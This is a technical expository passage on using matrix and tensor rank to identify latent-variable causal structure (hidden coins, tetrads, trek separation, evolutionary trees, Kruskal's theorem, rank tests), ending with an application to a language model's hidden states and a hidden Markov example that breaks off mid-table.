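The determinant of this matrix is about 0.0000085, which is not zero, so the rank is 4. Separating {X1, X3} from {X2, X4} requires both hidden coins, which together have four possible values. The flattening 14|23 has rank 4 for the same reason. No variable with fewer than four values could separate the copies in either of these ways, so the table shows that X1 belongs with X2 and X3 with X4.

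A table of one copy against another could not show this. The table of X1 against X3 has two rows and two columns, so its rank is at most 2 whatever produced it. Setting one copy against the other three doesn't help, because the matrix still has only two rows. When the observed variables are two-valued, the rank can reveal a two-valued latent variable only if each group contains at least two observed variables.

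The ranks also depend on how closely the coins are linked. If H1 and H2 always agreed, they would in effect be one coin, and all three flattenings would have rank 2. If they were independent, 12|34 would have rank 1 and the other two would still have rank 4.

This argument assumes that each hidden variable has two values. If they could have any number of values, Evans's reduction would replace H1 and H2 with a single latent parent of all four copies. That parent could produce any distribution, so the distribution could not reveal the pairing. For example, a single latent variable with four values, one for each combination of H1 and H2, reproduces both matrices exactly. The rank of 2 would then be a coincidence of parameter values, which a version of the faithfulness assumption for ranks rules out.

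*Unfolding Tensors to Identify the Graph in Discrete Latent Bipartite Graphical Models* (Gu, 2025) generalizes the coin example to models with a layer of latent variables above a layer of observed ones, such as diseases and their symptoms. Suppose each latent variable has r values and at least two observed children with no other latent parent. Gu proves that, under mild conditions on the probabilities, flattening the table with two observed variables against all the rest gives a matrix of rank r or less exactly when those two variables have the same latent parent and no other.

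### Tetrads and treks

Psychologists used a simpler form of this test long before it was applied to flattened probability tables. Charles Spearman, who proposed that one general ability lies behind people's results on many mental tests, worked with the correlations among four tests at a time. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of two correlations, one from each pair. The differences between these products are called tetrad differences.

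If a single common cause produces all the correlations in a linear model, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with the cause. The three products are then equal, and every tetrad difference is zero. For the hidden coins, the products are:

- ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = 0.36² = 0.1296
- ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = 0.288² ≈ 0.0829
- ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ = 0.288² ≈ 0.0829

One tetrad difference is zero and the other two are about 0.047, so the correlations give the same pairing as the flattenings. Each tetrad difference is the determinant of a two-by-two block of correlations, so it also tests rank. The block with X1 and X2 as rows and X3 and X4 as columns contains 0.288 four times, so its determinant is zero and its rank is 1. The block with X1 and X3 as rows and X2 and X4 as columns has 0.36 on the diagonal and 0.288 elsewhere, so its determinant is about 0.047 and its rank is 2.

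*Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2008) gives the general rule for linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, normally distributed noise. The rule uses treks. A trek between a and b is a pair of directed paths from a common source, one ending at a and the other at b. Either path can have length zero, so a directed path from a to b is also a trek.

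Let C_A and C_B be two sets of variables. The pair (C_A, C_B) trek-separates group A from group B if, on every trek between the two groups, the path to A passes through C_A or the path to B passes through C_B. Sullivant and colleagues prove that the rank of the block of covariances between A and B is at most the smallest value of |C_A| + |C_B| among pairs that trek-separate A from B, and equals it for almost all parameter settings.

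D-separation is a special case of trek separation. If C is a set of observed variables, A and B are independent given C exactly when the block with rows A ∪ C and columns B ∪ C has rank |C|. Trek separation is more general because the separating variables can be hidden. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes four observed variables with one latent parent. The data don't include the parent, so we can't condition on it to test whether X1 and X2 are independent of X3 and X4. But we can compute the covariances between the two pairs from the data, and they form a block of rank 1.

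The rank gives the size of the smallest separator but not its location in the graph, and a single variable may count twice. For example, suppose a₁ and b₁ both influence c, and c influences a₂ and b₂. Then c lies on the B side of the trek between a₁ and b₂, and on the A side of the trek between b₁ and a₂. To block both treks, c must therefore be in both C_A and C_B, and the block of covariances between {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂} has rank 2.

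Correlations are sufficient for linear models with normal noise, because they determine the whole distribution apart from its averages and scales. Gu points out that they are not sufficient for discrete variables. In the coin example, suppose the six correlations stay the same but the average product of all four copies rises from 0.1296 to 0.2. The same tetrad difference is still zero, but the 12|34 table now has rank 3, so no two-valued variable could separate the pairs.

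Tetrads can also miss a latent variable. A latent variable with r values can give a block of covariances rank r − 1, so if it has three values, all the tetrad differences may be nonzero even when the observed variables are independent given this variable alone. The flattenings of the probability table for four two-valued observed variables would still give evidence of it, because their rank could be at most 3 instead of 4.

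### Evolutionary trees

Biologists use flattenings to work out how species are related. The observed variables are the bases at one position in the DNA of several living species, and the latent variables are the bases that their extinct ancestors had at that position. Each variable has four possible values, and each position in the DNA is one observation in the sample.

Snyman and colleagues give an exact formula for the rank when every branching in the tree is two-way. If each variable has r values, the flattening A|B has rank r^k, where k is the smallest number of cut branches that separates the species in A from those in B. In the coin example, one cut between H1 and H2 separates {X1, X2} from {X3, X4}, so the rank is 2¹ = 2. Separating {X1, X3} from {X2, X4} takes two cuts, so the rank is 2² = 4. For the DNA of four species, the flattening has rank 4 for the correct grouping and 16 for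 the two wrong ones.

The formula requires every ancestral base and every change along a branch to have positive probability. It also requires that, for each branch, the distributions of the base at the end, given each possible base at the start, are linearly independent. An earlier published formula gave too high a rank for some trees. In one case it gave r⁴, but the rank could be at most r³ because removing three ancestors was enough to separate the groups. Snyman and colleagues corrected the formula, then learnt that Casanellas and Fernández-Sánchez had already proved an equivalent result by a different method.

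The program SVDQuartets takes the species four at a time, uses flattenings to infer a tree for each set of four, and combines these small trees into a large one. *Split scores* (2016) notes that biologists increasingly use it. The paper also reports that a correct grouping gives rank 8 instead of 4 if the DNA positions fall into two classes with different patterns of change, and rank 12 if they fall into three. Each class adds four hidden values, so four classes would allow rank 16, and the ranks for a set of four species would no longer reveal anything about the tree.

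### Tensor rank

A flattening divides the variables into two groups. Tensor rank is instead defined on the table in its original shape, with one dimension per variable. Each cell of a product table is then a product of numbers, one for each variable's value, and the tensor rank is the smallest number of product tables that add up to the full table. For two variables, this is the ordinary matrix rank. Flattening turns a product table into another product table, so a flattening's rank is never higher than the tensor rank.

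*Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any chosen observed variables, the tensor rank of their probability table equals the smallest number of joint values that any set of variables d-separating each pair of them has. These d-separating sets can contain any variables in the graph, observed or latent.

If a latent variable L has two values and its two observed children, X1 and X2, have three values each, the children's joint probability table is 3 × 3. This table is the sum of two product tables, one for L = 0 and one for L = 1, and its rank is 2. A 3 × 3 table can have rank 3, so the hidden variable restricts which tables are possible. If L has a third child with three values, the table of all three children has 27 cells and its tensor rank is still 2.

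In the coin example, H1 separates X1, X2 and X3 from one another, so the table of these three copies has tensor rank 2. The table of all four copies has tensor rank 4, because also separating X3 from X4 requires a set of variables with four joint values. The flattening 12|34 has rank 2 because only the pair X1, X2 needs to be separated from the pair X3, X4.

Any separating set provides a sum of product tables, one for each of its joint values, so the tensor rank can't be higher than the theorem says. The assumptions are there to ensure that no shorter sum exists:

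- The distribution factorises along the graph, and every value of every variable has positive probability.
- The distribution is faithful to the graph, and no group of latent variables has the same distribution as another group with fewer joint values.
- For each variable, the distributions it has under the different combinations of its parents' values are linearly independent. Chen and colleagues call this the full rank assumption.

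The last assumption is restrictive because it requires a variable to have at least as many values as its parents have combinations of values. A binary variable with two binary parents can't satisfy it, since the parents have four combinations.

The theorem fails for XOR. Let A and B be fair coins and C their XOR, with 0 coded as +1 and 1 as −1. The probability of each combination is (1/8) × (1 + abc), which is a sum of two product tables, so the tensor rank is 2. But separating all three variables from one another requires conditioning on two of them, which have four joint values. Making the coins unfair restores faithfulness, but the rank is still 2, so the theorem still fails.

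### Low rank without a matching latent variable

A latent variable with r values implies rank r or less, but a matrix of rank r or less doesn't always come from such a variable. The product tables that add up to the matrix may contain negative numbers, while tables that represent the values of a latent variable can't, because their entries are probabilities. The nonnegative rank is the smallest number of product tables without negative entries that add up to the matrix. It is also the smallest number of values with which a latent variable can separate A from B.

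For matrices of rank 1 or 2, the two kinds of rank are always equal. The rank of 2 for 12|34 therefore guarantees that some two-valued variable can account for that matrix. From rank 3 upwards they can differ. Suppose a shop receives equally many orders in each season, and every parcel arrives in either the season of the order or the next one, with equal probability:

| Season of order | Arrives in spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
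|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Winter | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

The spring and autumn rows have the same sum as the summer and winter rows, so the rank is 3. Yet no latent variable with three values can make order season and arrival season conditionally independent. In four of the cells, a parcel arrives in the season it was ordered. If one hidden value allowed both spring–spring and summer–summer, it would also allow a summer order to arrive in spring, which never happens. Any other two of these four cells would also allow an impossible combination, so each cell needs its own hidden value, and the nonnegative rank is 4.

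With more than two variables, the nonnegative rank can exceed the rank even when the rank is 2. The XOR table has tensor rank 2, but the two product tables that sum to it include negative numbers. A nonnegative product table that is zero wherever the XOR table is zero can be nonzero at only one of the four possible outcomes, so the nonnegative rank is 4.

The rank of a matrix is easy to compute. Row reduction and the singular value decomposition both find it in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's size. The singular value decomposition also gives the closest matrix of any chosen lower rank. Computing tensor rank is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every table. Computing nonnegative rank is NP-hard even for matrices.

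A tensor may not have a closest approximation of lower rank. Suppose exactly one of three binary variables is 1, and each is equally likely to be that one. The resulting probability table has tensor rank 3, but tables of rank 2 can come arbitrarily close to it. Each of these is the difference between two very large, nearly equal product tables. Writing the approximation as a sum of product tables with nonnegative entries prevents this cancellation, but finding the best fit is still difficult.

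### Testing rank on a sample

The ranks so far are for exact probabilities. Sampling noise shifts every cell a little, which almost always gives the matrix full rank. A test therefore has to check whether the matrix is close enough to one of lower rank for noise to explain the difference.

Singular values measure this distance. A 4 × 4 matrix has four of them, and its rank is the number that aren't zero. Its distance to the nearest rank-2 matrix is the square root of the sum of the squares of its two smallest singular values.

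| Flattening | Singular values | Distance from rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12\|34 | 0.282, 0.144, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 13\|24 | 0.272, 0.162, 0.018, 0.011 | 0.021 |

With 100 observations of the four copies, noise alone would typically put the estimated 12|34 matrix about 0.035 away from rank 2, which is more than the true distance for 13|24. With 10,000 observations, that distance would shrink to about 0.0035, and the two flattenings would be easy to tell apart. Even then, the sample could refute rank 2 for 13|24 but not prove it for 12|34, because matrices of rank 3 and 4 lie arbitrarily close to any matrix of rank 2.

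The natural test statistic is the squared distance multiplied by the sample size. If the true rank is r, this statistic approaches a weighted sum of chi-squared variables in large samples, whose weights depend on the unknown distribution. Other statistics have a fixed limiting distribution, but *Bootstrap Testing of the Rank of a Matrix* (2013) warns that they require inverting a large matrix, which can make them unreliable in small samples. It proposes the bootstrap instead, which estimates the effect of noise by drawing new samples from the data.

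Many tests also assume that the true rank is at least r, and are unreliable if it is lower. *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix* (Chen and Fang, 2018) shows that a popular test of this kind can reject too often or too rarely, depending on how the noise in different cells is correlated. This would matter in the coin example if H1 and H2 were independent, because the rank of 12|34 would then be 1 instead of 2.

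One remedy is to test rank 0, rank 1 and so on up to r, and to reject "rank r or less" only if every test rejects, but this is too cautious. In Chen and Fang's simulations with a 6 × 6 matrix and 1,000 observations, it wrongly rejected "rank 5 or less" 5% of the time, as intended, when the true rank was 5. When the true rank was lower, it almost never rejected, and it also tended not to detect full rank in matrices that differed only slightly from these lower-rank ones. Chen and Fang instead estimate the true rank by counting the singular values above a threshold, and use this estimate in a bootstrap. They have no general rule for choosing the best threshold, so they also offer a two-step version that allows for errors in the estimated rank.

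For linear models, researchers usually test the covariances with canonical correlations, which are the correlations between the best-matched weighted sums of the two groups. If the rank is r, all but r of these are zero. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) uses a standard test based on

−(N − (p + q + 3)/2) × Σ ln(1 − αᵢ²),

where N is the sample size, p and q are the numbers of variables in the two groups, and the sum covers the canonical correlations αᵢ after the r largest. If the rank is r, this follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with (p − r)(q − r) degrees of freedom.

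This test fails when the data are coarse versions of continuous quantities, like answers on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". *Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Dong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where treating the codes 1, 2 and 3 as measurements raises the rank of a covariance matrix from 1 to 3, even with unlimited data. Estimating the underlying correlations and using them in the standard test doesn't solve the problem, because the test then rejects far too often. Dong, Ng and colleagues instead shuffle one group's observations many times to see how large the statistic gets by chance. In simulations, this kept false rejections close to the intended 5%.

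They also examined a personality questionnaire with nearly 20,000 respondents. When they treated the answer codes as measurements, they had to lower the significance level to around 10⁻¹⁰ before the analysis found any structure. The rank of a flattened probability table doesn't depend on the codes, since renaming an answer only relabels a row or column. But if the latent variable is continuous, it has no fixed number of values to limit the rank.

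Testing tensor rank is less settled. Chen and colleagues search for the r nonnegative product tables whose sum best fits the data, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the remaining differences are too large for noise to explain. The search can get stuck on a poor fit, which would make the rank look too high, so they repeat it from several random starting points. They say that the lack of a more robust test significantly limits their method, and they describe finding one as an open problem.

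They also ran simulations with three-valued latent variables and four-valued observed ones, using an algorithm that combines the results of many rank tests into a graph. In the hardest case, with four latent variables, the algorithm missed 25% of them on average with 5,000 observations and 8% with 50,000. It never reported a latent variable that wasn't there, but it wrongly linked 40% of the unlinked pairs of latent variables with 5,000 observations and 5% with 50,000.

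## Recovering a whole latent graph, and the graphs that stay indistinguishable

The rank of one flattening gives the size of one separating set. An algorithm that recovers a whole graph has to combine many ranks, and it needs assumptions about the graph to rule out other explanations of the same ranks.

### One procedure from start to finish

Chen and colleagues build such an algorithm on their theorem about tensor rank. It relies on pure children, which are observed variables with exactly one latent parent and no other parents. Besides the theorem's own assumptions of faithfulness and full-rank tables, it requires that:

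- no arrows run between observed variables
- every latent variable has at least three pure children
- observed variables have more values than latent ones.

Suppose L1 has arrows to L2 and L3, which both have arrows to L4. Each latent variable has two values and three observed children, and each observed child has three values. The observed children are X1 to X3 for L1, X4 to X6 for L2, X7 to X9 for L3, and X10 to X12 for L4. The algorithm has data only on X1 to X12.

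1. It finds the number of latent values from the table of any two observed variables. The latent parent of either one separates them, so the rank is 2. (If latent variables differ in their number of values, the rank is the smaller of the two parents' numbers.)
2. It looks for triples with a common parent. X1, X2 and X3 pass, because their joint table with any fourth variable has tensor rank 2. X1, X2 and X4 fail when X5 is the fourth variable, because no single latent variable separates both X1 from X2 and X4 from X5. Merging the triples that overlap leaves four clusters, so there are four latent variables.
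3. It links every pair of latent variables, then removes the links it can explain away. To test whether L2 and L3 together separate L1 from L4, it takes one child of L1, one of L4, and two each of L2 and L3. The table of these six variables has tensor rank 2² = 4 if the separation holds and a higher rank if it doesn't. The separation holds, so the link between L1 and L4 goes. A similar test with L1 as the separator removes the link between L2 and L3.
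4. It looks for colliders. L1 separates L2 from L3 without any help from L4, so both arrows must point into L4.

The directions of the two links at L1 stay ambiguous, because a fork and a chain in either direction fit equally well. In general, the algorithm recovers every arrow from latent to observed variables, but it recovers the graph among the latent variables only up to Markov equivalence.

In the hardest case of Chen and colleagues' simulations, with 5,000 observations, the algorithm also assigned 12% of the observed variables to the wrong latent variable and missed 22% of the links between latent variables. With 50,000 observations, these errors fell to 3% and 5%. Testing whether two latent variables are separated by two others requires a table of six four-valued variables. This table has 4,096 cells, so 5,000 observations provide only slightly more than one per cell on average. Older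 algorithms did worse because they were designed for other kinds of model. One designed for linear models missed at least 83% of the latent variables in every setting, and one designed for trees missed half of them in the hardest case, however large the sample.

Chen and colleagues also report that the algorithm learned the correct structure from two real questionnaires. For the first, on political efficacy, it used answers from 1,719 respondents to group six items into the two expected clusters. The second, on self-esteem, depression and impulsiveness, is less convincing and had only 204 respondents. The algorithm found the three expected latent variables, but it dropped two of the twelve items and linked every pair of latent variables. The significance level also differed, at 0.0015 for the first questionnaire and 0.025 for the second.

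### Two pure children instead of three

Gu's unfolding method needs only two pure children per latent variable, and it works even when the observed variables have only as many values as the latent ones. It first uses the rank test from the previous section to find the pairs of pure children with a common parent. The number of groups these pairs form is the number of latent variables.

We can find the parents of the remaining observed variables from the ranks of further flattenings. With K latent variables that each take r values, we choose two pure children of each. To test whether a latent variable L is a parent of an observed variable Y, we put Y and one pure child of every latent variable except L in the rows, and the other pure child of every latent variable, including L, in the columns. If L is not a parent of Y, the rows depend on only K − 1 latent variables, so the rank is at most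 r^(K−1). Gu proves that the rank exceeds this bound exactly when L is a parent of Y.

This recovers the number of latent variables and all the arrows from latent to observed variables, whether or not the latent variables are independent. It doesn't recover the graph among the latent variables. Gu's argument also requires exact probabilities, and Gu leaves an algorithm for finite samples to future work.

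### Kruskal's theorem

We can know a table's rank without knowing which product tables add up to it. A matrix of rank two or more can be split into product tables in many ways. If a matrix is the sum of a₁ × b₁ and a₂ × b₂, where the a's are columns and the b's are rows, it is also the sum of (a₁ + a₂) × b₁ and a₂ × (b₂ − b₁). Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that, under certain conditions, a three-dimensional table has only one set of product tables of the smallest possible size that adds up to it.

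Suppose a three-way table is the sum of R product tables. Each product table is made from three vectors, one per dimension. Let the R vectors for the first dimension be the columns of a matrix A, those for the second the columns of B, and those for the third the columns of C. Let k_A be the largest number such that any k_A columns of A are linearly independent, and define k_B and k_C in the same way. Kruskal's theorem says that if

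k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

then no other R product tables add up to the same table.

For a two-valued latent variable with three two-valued children, R is 2. If each child's distribution differs between the two latent values, k_A, k_B and k_C are also 2, and the condition holds with equality (6 ≥ 6). The two product tables are then unique, and they determine the latent variable's distribution and each child's distribution given the latent value.

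Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, apply the theorem to K binary latent variables, which have 2^K joint values, so R = 2^K. They split the observed variables into three groups, one for each dimension of the table. In two of the groups, the distributions conditional on each of the 2^K joint values must be linearly independent, while in the third they only need to differ from one another, so that k_C is at least 2.

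Lee and Gu's condition on the graph, called double triangular, guarantees this without requiring pure children for every latent variable. In each of the first two groups, one observed variable has a single latent parent. Each subsequent variable must have one new latent parent and may also have any of the earlier ones, until the group covers every latent variable. Every latent variable also needs a child in the third group. For K latent variables, this requires at least 2K + 1 observed variables, whereas three pure children per latent variable requires 3K. The observed variables can be yes-or-no answers, which Chen and colleagues' conditions exclude, or continuous measurements.

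The theorem returns 2^K product tables without saying which joint value each one belongs to. An observed variable with one parent has only two different distributions across these tables, so we can use it to split them by that parent's value. The triangular order then lets us work out the other latent variables one at a time. The final step requires that, for any two latent variables, each has an observed child that the other lacks. Suppose instead that every child of H2 is also a child of H1, and define a new variable that equals H2 when H1 is 0 and the opposite of H2 when H1 is 1. Replacing H2 with this variable can leave the distribution of the observed data unchanged, because each child of H2 also depends on H1, which determines whether H2 was flipped. Lee and Gu give an example in which H1 and H2 are independent but H1 and the new variable are not, so we can't tell from the data whether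 the latent variables are linked.

When all these conditions hold, the method recovers every probability in the model, the arrows to the observed variables, and the latent graph up to Markov equivalence. Lee and Gu tested this in 300 simulations per setting with three latent and eight observed variables. The table gives the average number of wrong arrows when the latent variables form a chain.

| Graph from latent to observed variables | Wrong latent-to-observed arrows (of 24), 1,000 observations | 10,000 observations | Wrong latent links (of 3), 1,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
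|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the conditions | 1.90 | 1.48 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| One latent variable has too many children | 4.62 | 3.01 | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| One latent variable has too few children | 3.95 | 4.00 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Lee and Gu conclude that more data doesn't reduce errors when their conditions fail. This is roughly right for the links between latent variables, but when one latent variable had too many children, the number of wrong arrows to observed variables fell by about a third as the data increased.

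### Hierarchies and latent variables with observed causes

The methods so far require every latent variable to have observed children. In linear models, researchers can also find latent variables whose children are all hidden. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* describes an algorithm that works upwards from the observed variables, which must all be at the bottom of the graph. It tests the rank of the covariance matrix between each small group of observed variables and all the others. If the rank is k, and k is lower than the group's size would allow, the algorithm gives the group k latent parents. These parents then replace their children in the next round of tests, which uses the parents' observed descendants in their place. The search can group some variables wrongly, so two later stages correct the groups and the arrows.

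For this to work, a set of k latent variables needs k + 1 pure children, which can themselves be latent, and k + 1 other neighbours (variables linked to it by an arrow in either direction). A single latent variable therefore needs at least four neighbours.

Dong and colleagues extend the approach to graphs in which observed variables can influence one another and the latent variables. They prove, for example, that X1 and X2 have no arrow between them if there are two sets of observed variables, A and B, for which adding X1 to A and X2 to B leaves the rank of the covariance matrix between the two sets unchanged, while adding both variables to both sets raises it by 2. Without latent variables, this amounts to the usual test for conditional independence. If the graph meets further conditions, both algorithms recover all of it up to Markov equivalence, given unlimited data.

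| Method | Type of model | Main condition on the graph | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Discrete | Three pure children per latent variable | Arrows to observed variables; latent graph up to Markov equivalence |
| Gu | Discrete | Two pure children per latent variable | Arrows to observed variables |
| Lee and Gu | Two-valued latent variables, any observed ones | Double triangular, and no latent variable's children all shared with another | Arrows to observed variables; latent graph up to Markov equivalence; all probabilities |
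| *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery* | Linear | k + 1 pure children and k + 1 other neighbours for each set of k latent variables | Whole hierarchy up to Markov equivalence |
| Dong and colleagues | Linear | Similar, but observed variables can be causes | Whole graph up to Markov equivalence |

### Five other graphs for the four noisy copies

The example of two hidden coins with two noisy copies each meets Gu's conditions, so Gu's method finds two latent variables and the correct pairing. The example doesn't meet Chen and colleagues' conditions, because each coin has only two copies and each copy has no more possible values than the coin. If the pairing is right, the data also determine how accurate the copies are. X1 and X2 have the same correlation with X3, so they must be equally accurate copies of H1. Their correlation with each other is 0.36 = 0.6 × 0.6, so each has a correlation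 of 0.6 with H1 and is correct with probability 0.8.

If the two coins were independent, this argument would fail because the correlations with X3 would be zero. A correlation of 0.36 could then also come from 0.9 × 0.4, with one copy correct 95% of the time and the other 70%. This illustrates Gu's general result that two pure children per latent variable are enough to identify the graph but not always the probabilities. Three are always enough for both.

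Recovering the graph also depends on the assumptions. If the original arrow runs from H1 to H2, each of the following graphs reproduces all 16 probabilities exactly.

| Alternative graph | Settings that give the same table | Assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| The arrow runs from H2 to H1 | H2 is fair, and H1 agrees with it with probability 0.9 | None of those above |
| A hidden root causes both H1 and H2, with no arrow between them | The root is a fair coin that agrees with each with probability 0.947 | Every latent variable has an observed child |
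| A single latent variable causes all four copies | It has four values, one for each combination of H1 and H2 | Latent variables have two values |
| H1 causes all four copies, and an independent fair coin G also causes X3 and X4 | X3 and X4 each show heads with probability 0.92 or 0.56 when H1 is heads, and 0.44 or 0.08 when it is tails, depending on G | Every latent variable has two pure children |
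| H2 causes all four copies, H1 doesn't exist, and X1 has an arrow to X2 | When H2 is heads, X1 is heads with probability 0.74, and X2 with probability 0.78 if X1 is heads and 0.62 if not; the case of tails is the mirror image | No arrows between observed variables |

Reversing the arrow leaves the joint distribution unchanged, by Bayes' rule. The hidden root gives the same distribution because its correlation with each coin is 2 × 0.947 − 1 ≈ 0.894, and 0.894² ≈ 0.8, the correlation between H1 and H2.

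When H1 is heads in the original graph, X3 and X4 both show heads with probability 0.58, exactly one does with probability 0.32, and neither does with probability 0.10. The graph with the extra coin G gives the same three probabilities by mixing two equally likely cases. Each copy shows heads with probability 0.92 in one case and 0.56 in the other, so the probability of two heads is (0.92² + 0.56²)/2 = 0.58 and the probability of none is (0.08² + 0.44²)/2 = 0.10. Both graphs fit the data equally well, even though the two latent variables are dependent only in the original.

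Rank faithfulness also rules out the single four-valued latent variable, but it allows the last two graphs. In each, one two-valued latent variable separates {X1, X2} from {X3, X4}, while the other two pairings require a separating set with four joint values. Both graphs therefore imply the ranks of 2, 4 and 4.

Identifiability results differ in whether they allow such competitors. Gu's method recovers the right graph if the true graph has the required pure children. An analyst who is unsure whether it does has to consider graphs without them, and some of those may fit just as well. Lee and Gu state their result for the harder problem, where only the true graph has to be double triangular. They also prove that, when the observed variables are discrete, the model can be identifiable in this stricter sense only if every latent variable has at least three observed children, whereas each has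 only two in the coin example.

### Changes that leave every rank intact

In linear models with normally distributed noise, several changes to the graph have no effect on the ranks of the covariances.

Some changes to a latent graph can leave it indistinguishable from the original. One is reversing an arrow between latent variables without creating or removing a collider. Another is adding or removing a latent variable that has too few neighbours. The hidden root in the coin example has two neighbours, and including it makes no difference in the linear version either. Rank constraints also can't distinguish three observed variables with a single latent parent from three that are all directly linked. The signs of the correlations may still provide evidence, because a single latent parent can't make the product of the three correlations negative, and so can't explain three negative correlations.

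Latent variables with the same neighbours can also be mixed. Let F1 and F2 be independent, normally distributed causes of the same five observed variables. Rotating them, as one would rotate coordinate axes, gives two new variables that are also independent and normal, and the covariances of the observed variables don't change. We can choose the angle so that the observed variable X1 depends on only one of the new variables, so no data could show whether X1 has one latent parent or two. Dong and colleagues therefore treat latent variables with identical neighbours as a unit.

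### What non-Gaussian noise adds

If the noise is not normally distributed, most of this ambiguity disappears. The rotated versions of F1 and F2 would still be uncorrelated but no longer independent, so only the original pair would fit a model that requires independent causes.

Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*, work out exactly which graphs remain equivalent in this setting. They place no restrictions on the graph, which can even contain feedback loops. Each variable has its own independent noise, so every observed variable is a weighted sum of noise terms. Overcomplete independent component analysis recovers these weights from the distribution, up to the order and scale of the noise terms. It also recovers the number of latent variables, except for redundant ones. A set of latent variables is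 redundant if it has fewer than two children outside the set.

In a linear, non-Gaussian version of the coin example, the noise of H1 reaches all four observed variables, and the noise of H2 reaches only X3 and X4. If the arrow between H1 and H2 were reversed, the noise of H2 would reach all four, and the noise of H1 would reach only X1 and X2. With a hidden root, there would be three hidden sources of noise instead of two. The data could therefore reveal both the direction of the arrow and whether there is a hidden root. Dai and colleagues' rules allow no change to this graph, so it is the only member of its equivalence class.

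Other graphs remain partly ambiguous because the content of a latent variable is partly a matter of convention. Suppose L is latent, X is observed, and every child of L also has an arrow from X. We can replace L with L plus a multiple of X, then cancel the added term by adjusting the weights on the arrows from X to L's children. The data therefore can't show whether X has an arrow to L.

The general rule for adding an arrow from a to b matches latent variables other than a to variables on a list, which contains every variable except a and its children. Each latent variable can be matched to itself or to one of its children, if that variable is on the list, and no variable on the list can be used twice. The new arrow is undetectable exactly when every largest possible matching uses b. Dai and colleagues prove that adding and removing arrows in this way, together with reversing feedback loops,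 can produce every equivalent graph. These changes also preserve the ranks of the covariances, which depend on the same weights.

The classes can be large. With five variables, two of them latent, 480,640 connected graphs have no redundant latent variables, and they form 783 classes. Even unlimited data would leave about 600 graphs on average, many of them with feedback loops. Dai and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds the class from data, but they call it a proof of concept because it relies on overcomplete independent component analysis, which is known to be inefficient in practice. The result also depends on linearity, and the coins are not linear because their noise flips a value instead of adding to it.

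### When the assumptions fail, and whether a trained network could meet them

Applying these methods to a language model requires choosing the variables. Suppose a tester draws passages at random and asks the model the same twelve questions about each one, each in a separate call. Every prompt starts with the passage, so an ordinary language model computes the same hidden values for the passage in all twelve calls. These hidden values could serve as the latent variables and the twelve answers as the observed variables.

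If arrows connect observed variables, the algorithm may report latent variables that don't exist. In the last of the five alternative graphs for the coins, an arrow from X1 to X2 has the same observable effect as a latent variable. The tester can avoid this problem by using separate calls, so that no answer is part of the prompt for another.

The assumption of pure children is much harder to defend. In a typical network, each unit takes inputs from many units in the previous layer, and training doesn't require any answer to depend on just one latent variable. Without pure children, the recovered graph may have the right number of latent variables but the wrong arrows, as with the extra coin G. The double triangular condition is weaker, but it still requires some answers to have a single latent parent, which the answers alone can't confirm.

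If a latent variable has more values than the observed ones, the tables are too small to show it. A layer of a language model holds thousands of numbers, so it has far more possible states than any short answer does. The assumption that a latent variable has few enough values could be reasonable only for a coarse summary of those numbers, such as whether the passage is in French. The tester would also need some reason to think that the answers depend on the hidden values only through such summaries.

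The full-rank assumption fails if some latent values have no distinctive effect. Suppose a latent variable can be low, medium or high, and every answer's distribution for "medium" is the average of those for "low" and "high". All the two-way tables then have rank 2, and the algorithm reports two latent values instead of three. Lee and Gu replace this assumption with a weaker one, that an observed variable has a different distribution for each combination of its parents' values. They show that parity violates the weaker assumption too. If X2 depends only on whether H1 and H2 are equal, we can define a new latent variable as the XOR of H1 and H2 and make it the only parent of X2. Networks can compute parity, and they can learn to ignore distinctions that don't matter for their task, so we can't rely on either assumption.

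The algorithm can delete real links when faithfulness fails. If L1 and L2 are fair coins and L3 is usually their XOR, the algorithm would find each pair independent and report three unconnected latent variables.

In a trained network, faithfulness can fail even without such coincidences. Hidden values are normally computed without noise, so the passage determines all of them. Suppose the network computes H2 from H1 alone. Given H1, H2 is fixed, so it is independent of everything else, including the answers that depend directly on it. D-separation doesn't imply its independence from those answers, so the distribution is unfaithful to the graph. The network also violates Lee and Gu's requirement that every combination of latent values has positive probability, and Dai and colleagues' requirement that every variable has its own noise. The tester could treat whatever else varies between passages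 as noise, but that variation would have to affect each hidden quantity independently, and there is no reason to expect this when the network computes all of them from the same text.

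## What the rank of a language model's outputs reveals

Recovering a whole latent graph requires assumptions that a trained network is unlikely to meet, but a rank can be informative without most of them. For a system that produces sequences, the natural flattening has a row for each possible past and a column for each possible future. Each cell holds the probability of that past followed by that future.

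### Pasts, futures and hidden states

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence while moving among r hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The current state d-separates the past from the future, so the rank of the flattened table is a lower bound on r, the number of hidden states.

Suppose a machine makes parts in a quick stage followed by a slow one. In any minute, the quick stage ends with probability 1/2 and the slow stage with probability 1/4. When the slow stage ends, a bell rings and the machine starts the next part. An observer outside the room hears only the bell. Here is a corner of the flattened table, starting just after a bell, in units of 1/512:

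| Silent minutes so far | Next bell in 1 minute | In 2 minutes | In 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 80 |
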